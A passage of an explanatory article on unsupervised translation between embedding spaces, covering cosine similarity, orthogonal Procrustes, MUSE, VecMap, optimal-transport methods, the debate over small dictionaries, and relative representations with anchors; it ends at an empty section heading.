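# Unsupervised translation between the embedding spaces of independently trained models

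## What does it mean to translate between two embedding spaces?

Unsupervised translation between embedding spaces converts one AI model's vectors into the vectors that a separately trained model would produce for the same items, without any examples of items whose vectors are known in both models. Researchers first studied it as a way to match the vocabularies of two languages. Since 2025 they have extended it to whole texts, which also creates a security risk. Someone who steals a database of vectors from an unknown model may be able to translate them into a known model's space and infer what the documents were about.

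### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent an item such as a word, a text or an image. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of "cat" stored as [0.1, −0.4, 0.5, …]. A list of n numbers is also a direction in n-dimensional space, and training arranges these directions so that "cat" points nearly the same way as "kitten" and a very different way from "truck". An encoder is the model that turns items into embeddings. Its embedding space is the set of vectors it produces, together with the distances and angles between them.

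The usual gauge of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product, x·y, divided by the product of their lengths. To compute the dot product, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine equals the dot product.

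Two invented models with two-number embeddings are enough to show the problem.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

In Model A, dog and cat have cosine similarity 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, cat and car have 0.6, and dog and car have 0. Model B gives the same three values, so a search engine would rank results identically with either model. But the vectors for "dog" in A and B have cosine similarity 0. A's vector for "car" equals B's vector for "dog", so anyone who compared vectors directly across the models would take those two words for a perfect match.

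Model B's vectors are Model A's vectors rotated by 90 degrees. The rule (x, y) → (−y, x) maps each of A's three vectors onto B's vector for the same word, so the translated vector and B's vector have a cosine of 1.

Real encoders behave much the same way. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine of −0.03 between the vectors that two unrelated encoders, Granite and GTR, produce for the same text. Google's developer guide *Embeddings* describes the spaces of two successive Gemini encoders as "incompatible", so a customer who upgrades has to embed all stored data again.

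### Why training leaves the coordinates open

An encoder learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly it performs. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical current loss. For each query in a batch, the loss falls as the cosine between the query and its correct answer rises relative to the cosines between the query and wrong answers. The formula uses only cosines between the model's own vectors. Applying the same rotation to every vector leaves those cosines unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either.

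*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) notes that losses for embedding models usually depend only on distances or dot products, so any rotation or reflection of the space gives the same loss. The training process does not favour one orientation either. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a network's random starting weights have no preferred direction, rotating its internal vectors leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. The orientation is therefore random, and if the same algorithm is run twice on the same data, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time.

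Some models restrict the choice of rotation. Gemini Embedding 2 produces 3,072 numbers per item, but its developers also train the first 768 and the first 1,536 to work on their own. A rotation that mixed early coordinates with late ones would spoil those shorter versions. Many rotations are still possible, because rotating within coordinates 1–768, 769–1,536 or 1,537–3,072 preserves all three versions.

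Encoders that share a backbone can also have similarly oriented embedding spaces. Three of the encoders that Jha and colleagues tested, GTE, E5 and Stella, are built on the pretrained language model BERT. Without any translation, their vectors for the same text have average cosines between 0.38 and 0.68, and looking up the nearest vector finds the right text almost every time. Success on such a pair is therefore weak evidence that a translation method works.

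Some training objectives, however, do not even determine the cosines. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows this for models that learn two tables of vectors and fit only the products between them. Multiplying a coordinate by some factor in the first table and dividing it by the same factor in the second leaves the products unchanged but changes the cosines within each table arbitrarily. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) responds that the objective causes the problem, and that keeping all vectors at length 1 during training prevents this rescaling. Encoders trained directly on cosines, such as Gemini Embedding 2, do not have this problem.

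### The task

Two encoders, M₁ and M₂, each map an item d, such as a document, to a vector. Translation means finding a function F that maps the first encoder's vector, u = M₁(d), to a vector close to M₂(d), which the second encoder would have produced from the document itself. In Jha and colleagues' version of the problem, whoever builds F does not have d or M₂(d) and cannot run M₁.

The difficulty of translation depends on the number of pairs (or anchors), which are items whose embeddings are known in both spaces. With many pairs, it is an ordinary fitting problem. A few pairs narrow the choice of map but don't determine it. If we know only where "dog" goes in the example above, both the 90-degree turn and the reflection (x, y) → (y, x) fit, but the reflection wrongly puts "cat" at (0.6, 0.8). A second pair would rule out the reflection. In 768 dimensions, it takes 768 independent pairs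 to determine a rotation or reflection, so anyone with only twenty must infer the rest of the map from the shape of the two spaces.

Without pairs, a translation method can use only the shape of each space, but that can be enough. If the labels are removed from Model B, three points remain, with mutual cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Only one of them has a nonzero cosine with both of the others, so it must be "cat". The point whose cosine with "cat" is 0.8 is "dog". This works because the three cosines differ and both lists contain the same three words.

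That second condition separates matching from translation in the full sense. Matching means working out which entries correspond in two fixed lists that cover the same items. Translation means generating a new vector in the target space for an item that may not be on any list there. Vocabularies suit matching fairly well, since most words in one language have a counterpart in the other, but texts do not. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) compares a collection of sentences to a sparse sample from an "infinite" vocabulary, so two collections may have no sentences in common. Someone who steals a database of embeddings faces this problem, because no one will have embedded the same private documents with a second encoder. Still, solving either problem helps with the other. A map produces a matching when one looks up the nearest target to each translated vector, and even a rough matching supplies pairs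 for fitting a map.

### Fitting the map when pairs are known

Suppose there are N pairs. Put the source vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X and the target vectors, in the same order, as the columns of Y. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal map Q, a rotation or reflection, that brings the two as close together as possible:

minimise ‖QX − Y‖² subject to QᵀQ = I

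Here ‖QX − Y‖² is the sum of squared distances between each translated vector and its target, and the condition QᵀQ = I means that Q preserves all lengths and angles. A closed-form solution has been known since 1966. It uses the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ are orthogonal and Σ is a stretch along the axes. Dropping Σ gives the best map, Q = UVᵀ.

Since Q preserves lengths, the squared error equals a constant minus twice the sum of the dot products between translated vectors and their targets, so minimizing the error means maximizing that sum. In terms of the decomposition, the sum is the trace of (UᵀQV)Σ. The matrix UᵀQV is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when UᵀQV is the identity, which means Q = UVᵀ.

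For the three words above, YXᵀ has rows (−0.48, −1.36) and (1.64, 0.48). Its singular values are 2 and 1, and UVᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the 90-degree turn.

According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method requires spaces of equal dimension, a relation between them that is close to a rotation, and correspondences that are either given or induced from the data. Equal dimension is the least restrictive of these requirements. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) handles unequal dimensions with a semi-orthogonal matrix, which places the smaller space inside the larger one without distorting it.

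### Near-isometry

With plenty of pairs, one could fit a flexible map and assume little about the two spaces. Methods that work without pairs must rely on near-isometry, the condition that distances between items are almost the same in both spaces, up to a common scale. Dar's intuition is that the similarity of "I love your dog" and "I love my cat" comes from what the sentences mean, so it should depend little on which encoder is used.

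Maystre and colleagues prove that if the dot products in two spaces nearly agree, a good rotation exists between the spaces. Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the dot product of two items in one space and the dot product of the same two items in the other. Then, after the best orthogonal map, the average squared distance between a translated vector and its target is at most √(2D) × δ, where D is the number of dimensions. For vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, a δ of 0.01 guarantees an average cosine of at least 0.80 between translations and targets, while a δ of 0.05 guarantees only about 0.02. This is a worst case, and real encoders may well do better, but the theorem guarantees a good translation only when the dot products agree very closely. It also doesn't show how to find the rotation without pairs, or rule out a wrong rotation that fits equally well.

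Some pairs of models have more nearly isometric spaces than others. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that independently trained networks often learn the same space up to an orthogonal or similarly simple map. Image models and language models agree less closely. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared which items are neighbours in each space, then also required the distances between those neighbours to agree. Agreement on neighbours alone was robust and generally grew with model capacity, but agreement weakened steadily as the distance requirement became stricter. For such pairs, near-isometry is at best a rough approximation, and a single rotation should match broad categories more readily than individual items.

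### Measuring success

The most direct measure is the average cosine similarity between each translated vector F(u) and its true target M₂(d). Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations whose nearest neighbour among the candidate targets is the true match. Mean rank is the average position of the true match when the candidates are sorted from nearest to farthest from the translation. A mean rank of 1 is perfect, and chance gives about n/2 with n candidates.

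Average cosine alone can mislead. Jha and colleagues compared their translator with optimal transport, which assigns each source vector to one of the candidate targets. Both had an average cosine of 0.83 when translating from GTR to E5. But the translator put the true match first 84% of the time, while optimal transport essentially never did. On average, optimal transport ranked the true match 3,888th of 8,192, little better than chance. E5's vectors are evidently so close together that even a wrong one has a high cosine with the right one.

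FOSCTTM, the "fraction of samples closer than the true match", comes from biology. *Jointly Embedding Multiple Single-Cell Omics Measurements* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used it to judge how well two kinds of measurement on the same cells had been matched. It is the fraction of candidates that lie closer to an item than its true match does, averaged over all items in both directions. A perfect score is 0 and chance gives 0.5. FOSCTTM is in effect the mean rank of the true match, scaled so that it does not depend on the number of candidates. It makes modest results look good, since a score of 0.15 among 8,192 candidates means that, on average, about 1,200 wrong candidates are closer than the true match.

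Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, grades the two spaces themselves and involves no translation. Take the same n items in both, shift each space so that its average vector is zero, and write down the table K of dot products between all pairs of items in the first space and the corresponding table L for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long list:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

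CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotation and uniform scaling don't change it, so Models A and B score exactly 1. High raw scores need some caution. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recalibrated CKA between image and language models against chance and found that it no longer rose with model capacity, though agreement about neighbours still did.

All five measures need true pairs. The first four are defined in terms of the true match. The requirement is less obvious for CKA, but row i of both tables must describe the same item. Swapping Model B's rows for "cat" and "car" lowers the score from 1 to 0.17, while swapping "dog" and "car" lowers it only to 0.95, so a high score does not prove that the pairing is right. When researchers report these scores for an unpaired method, they have usually run both encoders on the same test items and withheld the pairing during fitting.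 Someone who has only the two sets of vectors cannot compute any of these scores and needs indirect checks.

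## How were the word vectors of two languages matched without a dictionary?

The first method used a dictionary. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (*Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, 2013) plotted the vectors for the numbers one to five and for a few animals in English and Spanish, and saw nearly the same arrangement in both. They concluded that a simple map could carry one language's vectors onto the other's. Over the next five years, researchers reduced the number of word pairs needed to find that map from 5,000 to 25, and then to none.

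### A linear map from 5,000 known words (2013)

Mikolov and colleagues trained word vectors for each language separately, with a model that predicts a word from the words around it. Words that occur in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. They then ran the 5,000 most frequent source words through Google Translate and fitted a matrix W to the resulting pairs:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the vector of a source word and zᵢ the vector of its translation. Unlike a Procrustes solution, W may stretch and skew the space, and the two spaces may differ in dimension. The best English-to-Spanish map went from 800 dimensions to 200. To translate a new word, one multiplies its vector by W and finds the target word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

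On the next 1,000 words by frequency, top-1 accuracy was 33% from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech, compared with 13% and 5% for matching words by spelling. Using vectors trained on billions of words of news raised the Spanish figure to 53%. The abstract's figure of almost 90% counts a translation as correct if it is among the five nearest words, and it covers only the 54% of test words on which the method was most confident. From English to Vietnamese, top-1 accuracy was 10%, partly because the test counted synonyms as errors.

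Two changes helped researchers later drop the dictionary. In 2015, Xing and colleagues found that an orthogonal W works better, which turns the fitting into the Procrustes problem. In 2017, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre introduced self-learning, a loop that fits a map to a small dictionary, uses the map to produce a larger dictionary, and fits again. Starting from 25 word pairs, the loop reached 37.3% accuracy in translating English words into Italian, compared with 39.7% from 5,000 pairs. With a much worse starting dictionary, the loop got stuck on a bad map, so researchers still needed a way to find a good enough starting point without any word pairs.

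### MUSE: an adversarial start (2017)

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training to learn a mapping from one language's word vectors to the other's. Their method is known as MUSE, after the software library they released with it. They used 300-dimensional vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia and kept the 200,000 most frequent words in each.

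The first stage trains two things against each other. One is the map W. The other is a discriminator, a small neural network that receives a vector and estimates the probability that it is a translated source vector, Wx, and not a genuine target vector, y. The discriminator's loss is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(source | Wxᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ log P(target | yⱼ)

and W's loss is the same expression with the labels "source" and "target" exchanged. Training alternates between the two, so W moves towards a position in which the discriminator can't tell the two clouds of vectors apart. Nothing in either loss mentions a word pair. The method relies on the clouds being irregular enough that they coincide only when most words land near their translations.

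After each update a correction keeps W close to orthogonal:

W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, with β = 0.01

This update changes each singular value s of W, the factor by which W stretches one direction, to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.01, a value of 1 does not change, 1.1 falls to about 1.098, and 0.9 rises to about 0.902. Repeated small corrections therefore keep W close to a rotation or reflection.

The second stage builds a pseudo-dictionary. Conneau and colleagues used only frequent words, because rare words have noisier vectors, and kept only mutual nearest neighbours, which are pairs in which each word is the other's closest match after translation. They then replaced the adversarial map with the Procrustes solution for the pseudo-dictionary. Repeating this refinement usually added less than one percentage point.

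Both the pseudo-dictionary and the final translations depend on finding nearest neighbours, which is unreliable in high-dimensional spaces. Some vectors, called hubs, are near neighbours of a great many others, while other vectors are nobody's nearest neighbour. A hub therefore turns up as the "translation" of many unrelated words. MUSE corrects for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

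CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

The term r_T(Wx) is the average cosine between the translated vector and its K nearest target vectors, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between the target vector and its K nearest translated source vectors. Conneau and colleagues set K to 10 and found that 5 or 50 gave essentially the same results.

Suppose the translated vector for Spanish "gato" has a cosine of 0.70 with a hub and 0.65 with "cat". Ranked by cosine alone, the hub comes first. But the hub is close to many vectors, so its r_S is 0.60, compared with 0.45 for "cat". If r_T for "gato" is 0.50, the hub's CSLS is 1.40 − 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.30 and that of "cat" is 1.30 − 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.35, so "cat" now ranks higher. The r_T term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect this choice. It does affect the reverse search, for the source word closest to "cat", and therefore which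 pairs are mutual neighbours.

The table gives top-1 accuracy with CSLS, in percent. The first number in each cell is for translation from English and the second for translation into English.

| Language | Procrustes with a 5,000-word dictionary | MUSE before refinement | MUSE after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 / 82.9 | 75.7 / 79.7 | 81.7 / 83.3 |
| French | 81.1 / 82.4 | 77.8 / 71.2 | 82.3 / 82.1 |
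| German | 73.5 / 72.4 | 70.1 / 66.4 | 74.0 / 72.2 |
| Russian | 51.7 / 63.7 | 37.2 / 48.1 | 44.0 / 59.1 |
| Chinese | 42.7 / 36.7 | 23.4 / 28.3 | 32.5 / 31.4 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 / 25.3 | 18.6 / 16.6 | 28.2 / 25.6 |

For Spanish, French and German, MUSE performed as well as a method given 5,000 translations, but for Russian and Chinese it scored 5 to 10 points lower. Conneau and colleagues suggest that MUSE could sometimes do better than that method because its pseudo-dictionary may hold more than 5,000 words.

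Vectors trained on Wikipedia were easier to match because Wikipedias in different languages cover much the same subjects. MUSE scored 66.2% from English to Italian with Wikipedia vectors and 45.1% with vectors trained on general web pages.

### VecMap: a start from sorted similarities (2018)

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, replaced adversarial training with a direct comparison of the two spaces. Their method, VecMap, begins with one table per language, in which each row lists a word's similarities to all the words in that language. Rows from the two tables cannot be compared column by column, because nobody knows which columns correspond. VecMap therefore sorts each row from highest to lowest, which keeps the similarity values but discards which words they belong to.

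In the example of Models A and B, Model A's sorted rows are (1, 0.8, 0) for "dog", (1, 0.8, 0.6) for "cat" and (1, 0.6, 0) for "car". Model B has the same three sorted rows, so each word has one exact match, which is correct.

With real languages, the profiles only roughly agree. VecMap normalises the vectors and takes the matrix square root of each similarity table, which worked better in practice. It then compares the profiles of the 4,000 most frequent words. The resulting English-to-Italian dictionary was right for 0.52% of words, which is too few to be useful for translation. However, the map fitted to it gave true translations an average cosine of 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map fitted to known pairs.

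Self-learning does the rest. The plain version got stuck from such a weak start, so Artetxe and colleagues changed how the loop builds its dictionaries:

- Random dropout sets most entries of the table of cross-language similarities to zero, so that the dictionary varies from round to round and the loop can leave a bad solution. At first each entry survives with probability 0.1. The probability doubles whenever progress stalls for 50 rounds.
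- Only the 20,000 most frequent words of each language take part.
- CSLS replaces plain cosine.
- The loop looks up neighbours in both directions and joins the two dictionaries, so that a few popular target words can't dominate.

After the loop has settled, a last step gives more weight to the directions that correlate best across the two languages. In tests that removed one component at a time, accuracy fell to about zero on all four language pairs without the sorted-similarity start or without CSLS. Removing dropout made no difference for German, Italian or Spanish, but Finnish failed without it.

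Artetxe and colleagues ran VecMap and MUSE ten times on each of several language pairs, with MUSE at its default settings. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 5%, and the averages below include the failed runs.

| Direction and type of text | MUSE: successful runs | MUSE: average accuracy | VecMap: successful runs | VecMap: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, Wikipedia | 10 of 10 | 75.8% | 10 of 10 | 76.3% |
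| Italian to English, Wikipedia | 10 of 10 | 67.0% | 10 of 10 | 66.9% |
| Turkish to English, Wikipedia | 5 of 10 | 14.3% | 10 of 10 | 35.9% |
| English to German, web | 9 of 10 | 42.2% | 10 of 10 | 48.2% |
| English to Spanish, web and news | 6 of 10 | 21.2% | 10 of 10 | 37.3% |
| English to Italian, web | 3 of 10 | 13.6% | 10 of 10 | 48.1% |
| English to Finnish, web | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 10 of 10 | 32.6% |

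MUSE's averages are low mostly because some runs failed completely. From English to Italian, three of its ten runs succeeded, averaging about 45%, close to VecMap's score. The other seven found almost no correct translations. Whether a run succeeded depended on the random starting point of the adversarial training.

### Two formulations as optimal transport (2018)

MUSE and VecMap are both sequences of steps that rely on heuristics. Two other groups tried to express the whole problem as minimising a single quantity. They used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one set of points onto another at the least total cost, where the cost is usually the distance each point moves. That distance is meaningless between unaligned spaces, and the two groups dealt with this in different ways.

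Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, avoided comparing vectors across languages at all. Let Cᵢₖ be the similarity of words i and k in the first language, and C′ⱼₗ that of words j and l in the second. The unknown is a table Γ, whose entry Γᵢⱼ measures how strongly word i is matched with word j. Each word has a fixed total weight to distribute. The Gromov-Wasserstein objective is

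minimise Σ ½(Cᵢₖ − C′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l

A matching has low distortion if words that are similar in one language are matched to words that are equally similar in the other. In the three-word example, with a weight of 1/3 per word, the right matching has a distortion of 0. Exchanging "cat" and "car" raises it to 0.142, but exchanging "dog" and "car" raises it to only 0.009, so a little noise in the similarities could give that wrong matching the lowest distortion.

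The objective doesn't include a rotation, and the spaces may have different dimensions, but the optimisation problem is hard and has many local minima. The algorithm approaches it by solving a series of ordinary transport problems, each slightly smoothed to make it easier to solve. Memory limited Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to matching 20,000 words per language, so they used those matches to fit a Procrustes map for the rest.

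On the Wikipedia vectors, this method scored 81.7% from English to Spanish, the same as MUSE, and took 37 minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 957 for MUSE. From English to Russian it scored 45.1%. On the harder web vectors, it matched VecMap for Italian and Spanish but scored only 18.3% for Finnish, against 33.5% for VecMap's best run. Without rescaling the two similarity tables to the same range, the scores on the web vectors fell from 18.3% to 6.8% for Finnish and from 37.6% to 12.5% for Spanish.

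Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, kept the rotation and solved for it together with the matching:

minimise ‖XQ − PY‖² over orthogonal Q and permutations P

The rows of X and Y now represent words. Q rotates the source vectors, and P reorders the target words so that each is in the same row as its supposed translation. It is easy to find either Q or P when the other is known, since the Procrustes solution gives Q, and finding P is a standard assignment problem, in which words are paired one to one to minimize the total squared distance between their vectors. But alternating between the two steps soon gets stuck, because a bad matching yields a bad rotation, which then reproduces the bad matching.

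Grave and colleagues made two changes. First, each round draws a random batch of words from each language, 500 at first and 2,000 by the end, matches only those, and adjusts Q slightly to bring the matched words closer together. Changing the batch each round keeps the process from settling too early. Second, the starting point comes from an easier problem, which compares the two languages' similarity tables for their 2,500 most frequent words and allows fractional matches. That problem is convex, so it has no false minima.

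They tested this start on pairs of English vector sets, where the correct matches are known. When two different algorithms had produced the sets, a random start led to 59% accuracy and the convex start to 98.5%. The convex solution on its own matched essentially no words correctly, but it still gave the later steps a useful starting point, as VecMap's initial dictionary did with 0.52% accuracy.

After the same refinement as in MUSE, Wasserstein Procrustes reached 82.8% from English to Spanish, 75.4% to German and 43.7% to Russian, compared with 81.7%, 74.0% and 44.0% for MUSE. On these benchmarks, the choice of objective mainly affected how reliably and quickly a method found roughly the right rotation, and mattered little after that.

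### The objection that a small dictionary is better (2019)

By 2019, several papers had reported that mapping without a dictionary equalled or beat mapping with one. In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019), Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues argued that the comparison was unfair because the unsupervised systems used self-learning and elaborate normalisation, which the dictionary-based baselines usually lacked. They took VecMap, which earlier surveys had found to be the most robust method, and changed only whether it started from sorted similarities or from 500 to 5,000 known translation pairs.

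They tested all 210 translation directions among 15 languages. English was not one of them, whereas every pair in the VecMap experiments had included it. They scored each direction by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the true translation, so a perfect score is 1. They counted a direction as failed only if all five runs scored near zero. VecMap without a dictionary scored 0.01 or less in 87 of the 210 directions. It failed in every direction from Korean and from Thai, and in 10 of 14 from Basque.

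With 500 or 1,000 known word pairs, the same self-learning procedure never failed and beat the unsupervised version in all 210 translation directions. From Finnish to Korean, for example, 500 pairs raised the score from 0.000 to 0.192. The choice of baseline also explains the earlier results. A plain Procrustes map fitted to 1,000 pairs averaged 0.071, below the unsupervised system's 0.140, so a comparison with that baseline would have made the dictionary seem useless. Self-learning with a 5,000-word dictionary and full normalisation averaged 0.302.

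Vulić and colleagues also noted that unsupervised mapping works for closely related languages, where translation pairs are already easy to find from similar spellings, but often fails for distant languages, where pairs are harder to find. In *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning* (2019), Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues likewise doubted that good mappings are always possible without much supervision.

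*A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), the closest thing to a reply, largely conceded the point. VecMap's three developers wrote it with Ruder and Yogatama of the AI company DeepMind. It calls the combination of plentiful text and no translations unrealistic. Self-learning had already worked with 25 word pairs. At the time, Wikipedia existed in 307 languages, while the PanLex project had word lists of at least 20 entries for 6,854 language varieties and at least 200 entries for 2,364.

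They gave other reasons for the research. It is scientifically interesting that two languages can be aligned from independent samples at all, and the strict setting shows how much can be learned from structure alone. Such methods may also be useful where supervision is impossible, as with unknown or even non-human languages.

The objection is convincing for languages, because somebody nearly always knows 500 words of both. It is much weaker for a stolen database of embeddings, where the thief may have no way to get matched pairs. But the 87 failures are still a warning there, because they show how badly a good unsupervised method can do when two spaces differ in shape.

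### What replaced these methods

The mappings' main use was to start up translation systems that learn without translated sentences, two of which appeared in late 2017. In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017) reported a French-to-English score of 15.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Adding 100,000 translated sentences raised the score to 21.8. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) reported 15.1 on a similar English–French test. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) extended VecMap from words to short phrases by fitting the map on the 20,000 most frequent words and applying it to everything else.

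Multilingual pretraining then took over this role. Developers train one model on text in many languages at once, so the languages' vectors share a space from the start and don't have to be mapped. Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues report that by 2020 the strongest unsupervised translation systems started from such models. Separately trained word vectors still needed less computation and were good enough for simpler tasks.

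Large language models eventually overtook the mappings at word translation too. *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models* (Li, Korhonen and Vulić, 2023) set new records for many language pairs by putting a few known translations into the prompt. Without known translations, the models still lagged behind VecMap on less common languages. *Self-Augmented In-Context Learning for Unsupervised Word Translation* (Li, Korhonen and Vulić, 2024) closed that gap with a form of self-learning. Its method was to have the model translate frequent words, keep only the answers that it translated back to the original word, and use these as examples in later prompts.

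With the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this gave 61.8% accuracy over 20 directions between major European languages, against 46.6% for VecMap. For Bulgarian, Catalan and Hungarian, it gave 45.5%, against 36.8% for VecMap. The comparison is not quite even, because a language model is trained on several languages together, probably including some translations, while VecMap is given two unconnected sets of vectors.

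Few researchers now align separately trained word vectors. *How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure* (2025) describes multilingual embeddings as the default and finds fewer and fewer studies of single-language embeddings, mostly for languages with little text. In most of that paper's tests, though, combining alignment with multilingual embeddings translated words better than either did alone. Small dictionaries are also still used, and in *Dictionaries to the Rescue* (2025) they give a language model starting vectors for the vocabulary of a new language. For languages with little text, this used less than a tenth of the data and still beat a method that learns the vectors from text, though the text-based method did better for German and Japanese.

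Researchers have also applied these algorithms outside language, in settings where no dictionary exists. *On the invertibility of a voice privacy system using embedding alignement* (2021) applies Wasserstein Procrustes to speaker embeddings (vectors that represent a person's voice) to study whether an attacker could undo a system meant to hide who is speaking.

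## What can two models share once they agree on a few reference examples?

Known pairs can be used to fit a mapping from one space to another, and can also give both models a common coordinate system. Each model embeds the same list of reference items, called anchors, and any other item is then represented by its similarity to each anchor. Dar compares anchors to landmarks on a map: if they are numerous and varied enough, a point can be located by how close it is to each one. A classifier trained on one model's similarity scores can then be applied to another model's, usually with some loss of accuracy.

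### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced this kind of description. For an encoder E and anchors a₁ to aₖ, the relative representation of an item x is

r(x) = [cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(aₖ))]

With 300 anchors, the list has 300 numbers regardless of the encoder's dimension, so lists from a 384-dimensional encoder and a 768-dimensional encoder can be compared directly.

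Suppose a second model's vectors are the first model's after an orthogonal map Q and a rescaling by c. For the vectors u and v of any two items,

cos(cQu, cQv) = c²uᵀQᵀQv / (c‖u‖ × c‖v‖) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = cos(u, v)

because QᵀQ = I and Q preserves lengths. Every entry of r(x) is such a cosine, so the whole list stays the same.

In this example, the invented Models A and B from earlier share "dog" and "cat" as anchors. Model A has "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0.8, 0.6). Model B's space is rotated by 90 degrees, so it has them at (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). A third word, "wolf", is at (0.96, −0.28) in A. The rotation alone would put "wolf" at (0.28, 0.96) in B. If B also doubles the length of that vector, "wolf" is at (0.56, 1.92).

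| | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| "wolf" in Model A | 0.96 × 1 − 0.28 × 0 = 0.96 | 0.96 × 0.8 − 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.60 |
| "wolf" in Model B | (0.56 × 0 + 1.92 × 1) / 2 = 0.96 | (−0.56 × 0.6 + 1.92 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.60 |

Both models describe "wolf" as (0.96, 0.60), though their own vectors for it point in quite different directions.

A shift does change the result. If Model B added 1 to the first coordinate of every vector, "wolf" would become (0.99, 0.98). Moschella and colleagues therefore assume that both spaces are centred, which the normalisation steps in many neural networks roughly ensure. Using too few anchors also loses information. With 300 anchors in 768 dimensions, two items can differ in at least 468 directions without changing their similarities to the anchors.

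### Accuracy in the original experiments

Moschella and colleagues first compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 shared words. With 300 random anchors, the mean reciprocal rank of the matching word was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, compared with 0.00 for the raw vectors. Only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both spaces. Matching images between two vision models was harder, with a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.27 to 0.30 using 500 anchors.

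The next test used four language models, each pretrained on a different language. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on English Amazon reviews to separate good ratings from bad, then gave it relative representations of reviews in the other languages. The anchors were either English reviews and their machine translations or 768 Wikipedia sentences that exist in all four languages. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

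| Language of the reviews | Classifier trained on that language | English classifier, raw vectors | English classifier, translated reviews as anchors | English classifier, Wikipedia anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 91.6 | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 88.2 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 83.3 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

With translated reviews as anchors, the borrowed classifier scored 9 to 18 points below one trained on the language itself. On the harder task of predicting a review's star rating, it scored 37 to 52. Without anchors, XLM-R, a model trained on many languages at once, scored 58 to 60 on the same three languages, so joint training is better where it is possible.

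Image classifiers lost between 7 and 50 points when given another model's encoder. On 20 categories of everyday images, a classifier built for one vision transformer scored 93.2 with its own encoder and 84.3 with a smaller transformer's. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the same swap lowered the score from 80.9 to 48.3. The classifier built for RexNet, a different type of network, did worst on the 20 categories, falling from 82.1 to between 53 and 60. Moschella and colleagues suspected that this was because RexNet's embeddings have 1,280 dimensions, more than the number of anchors.

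### Captioned images as anchors

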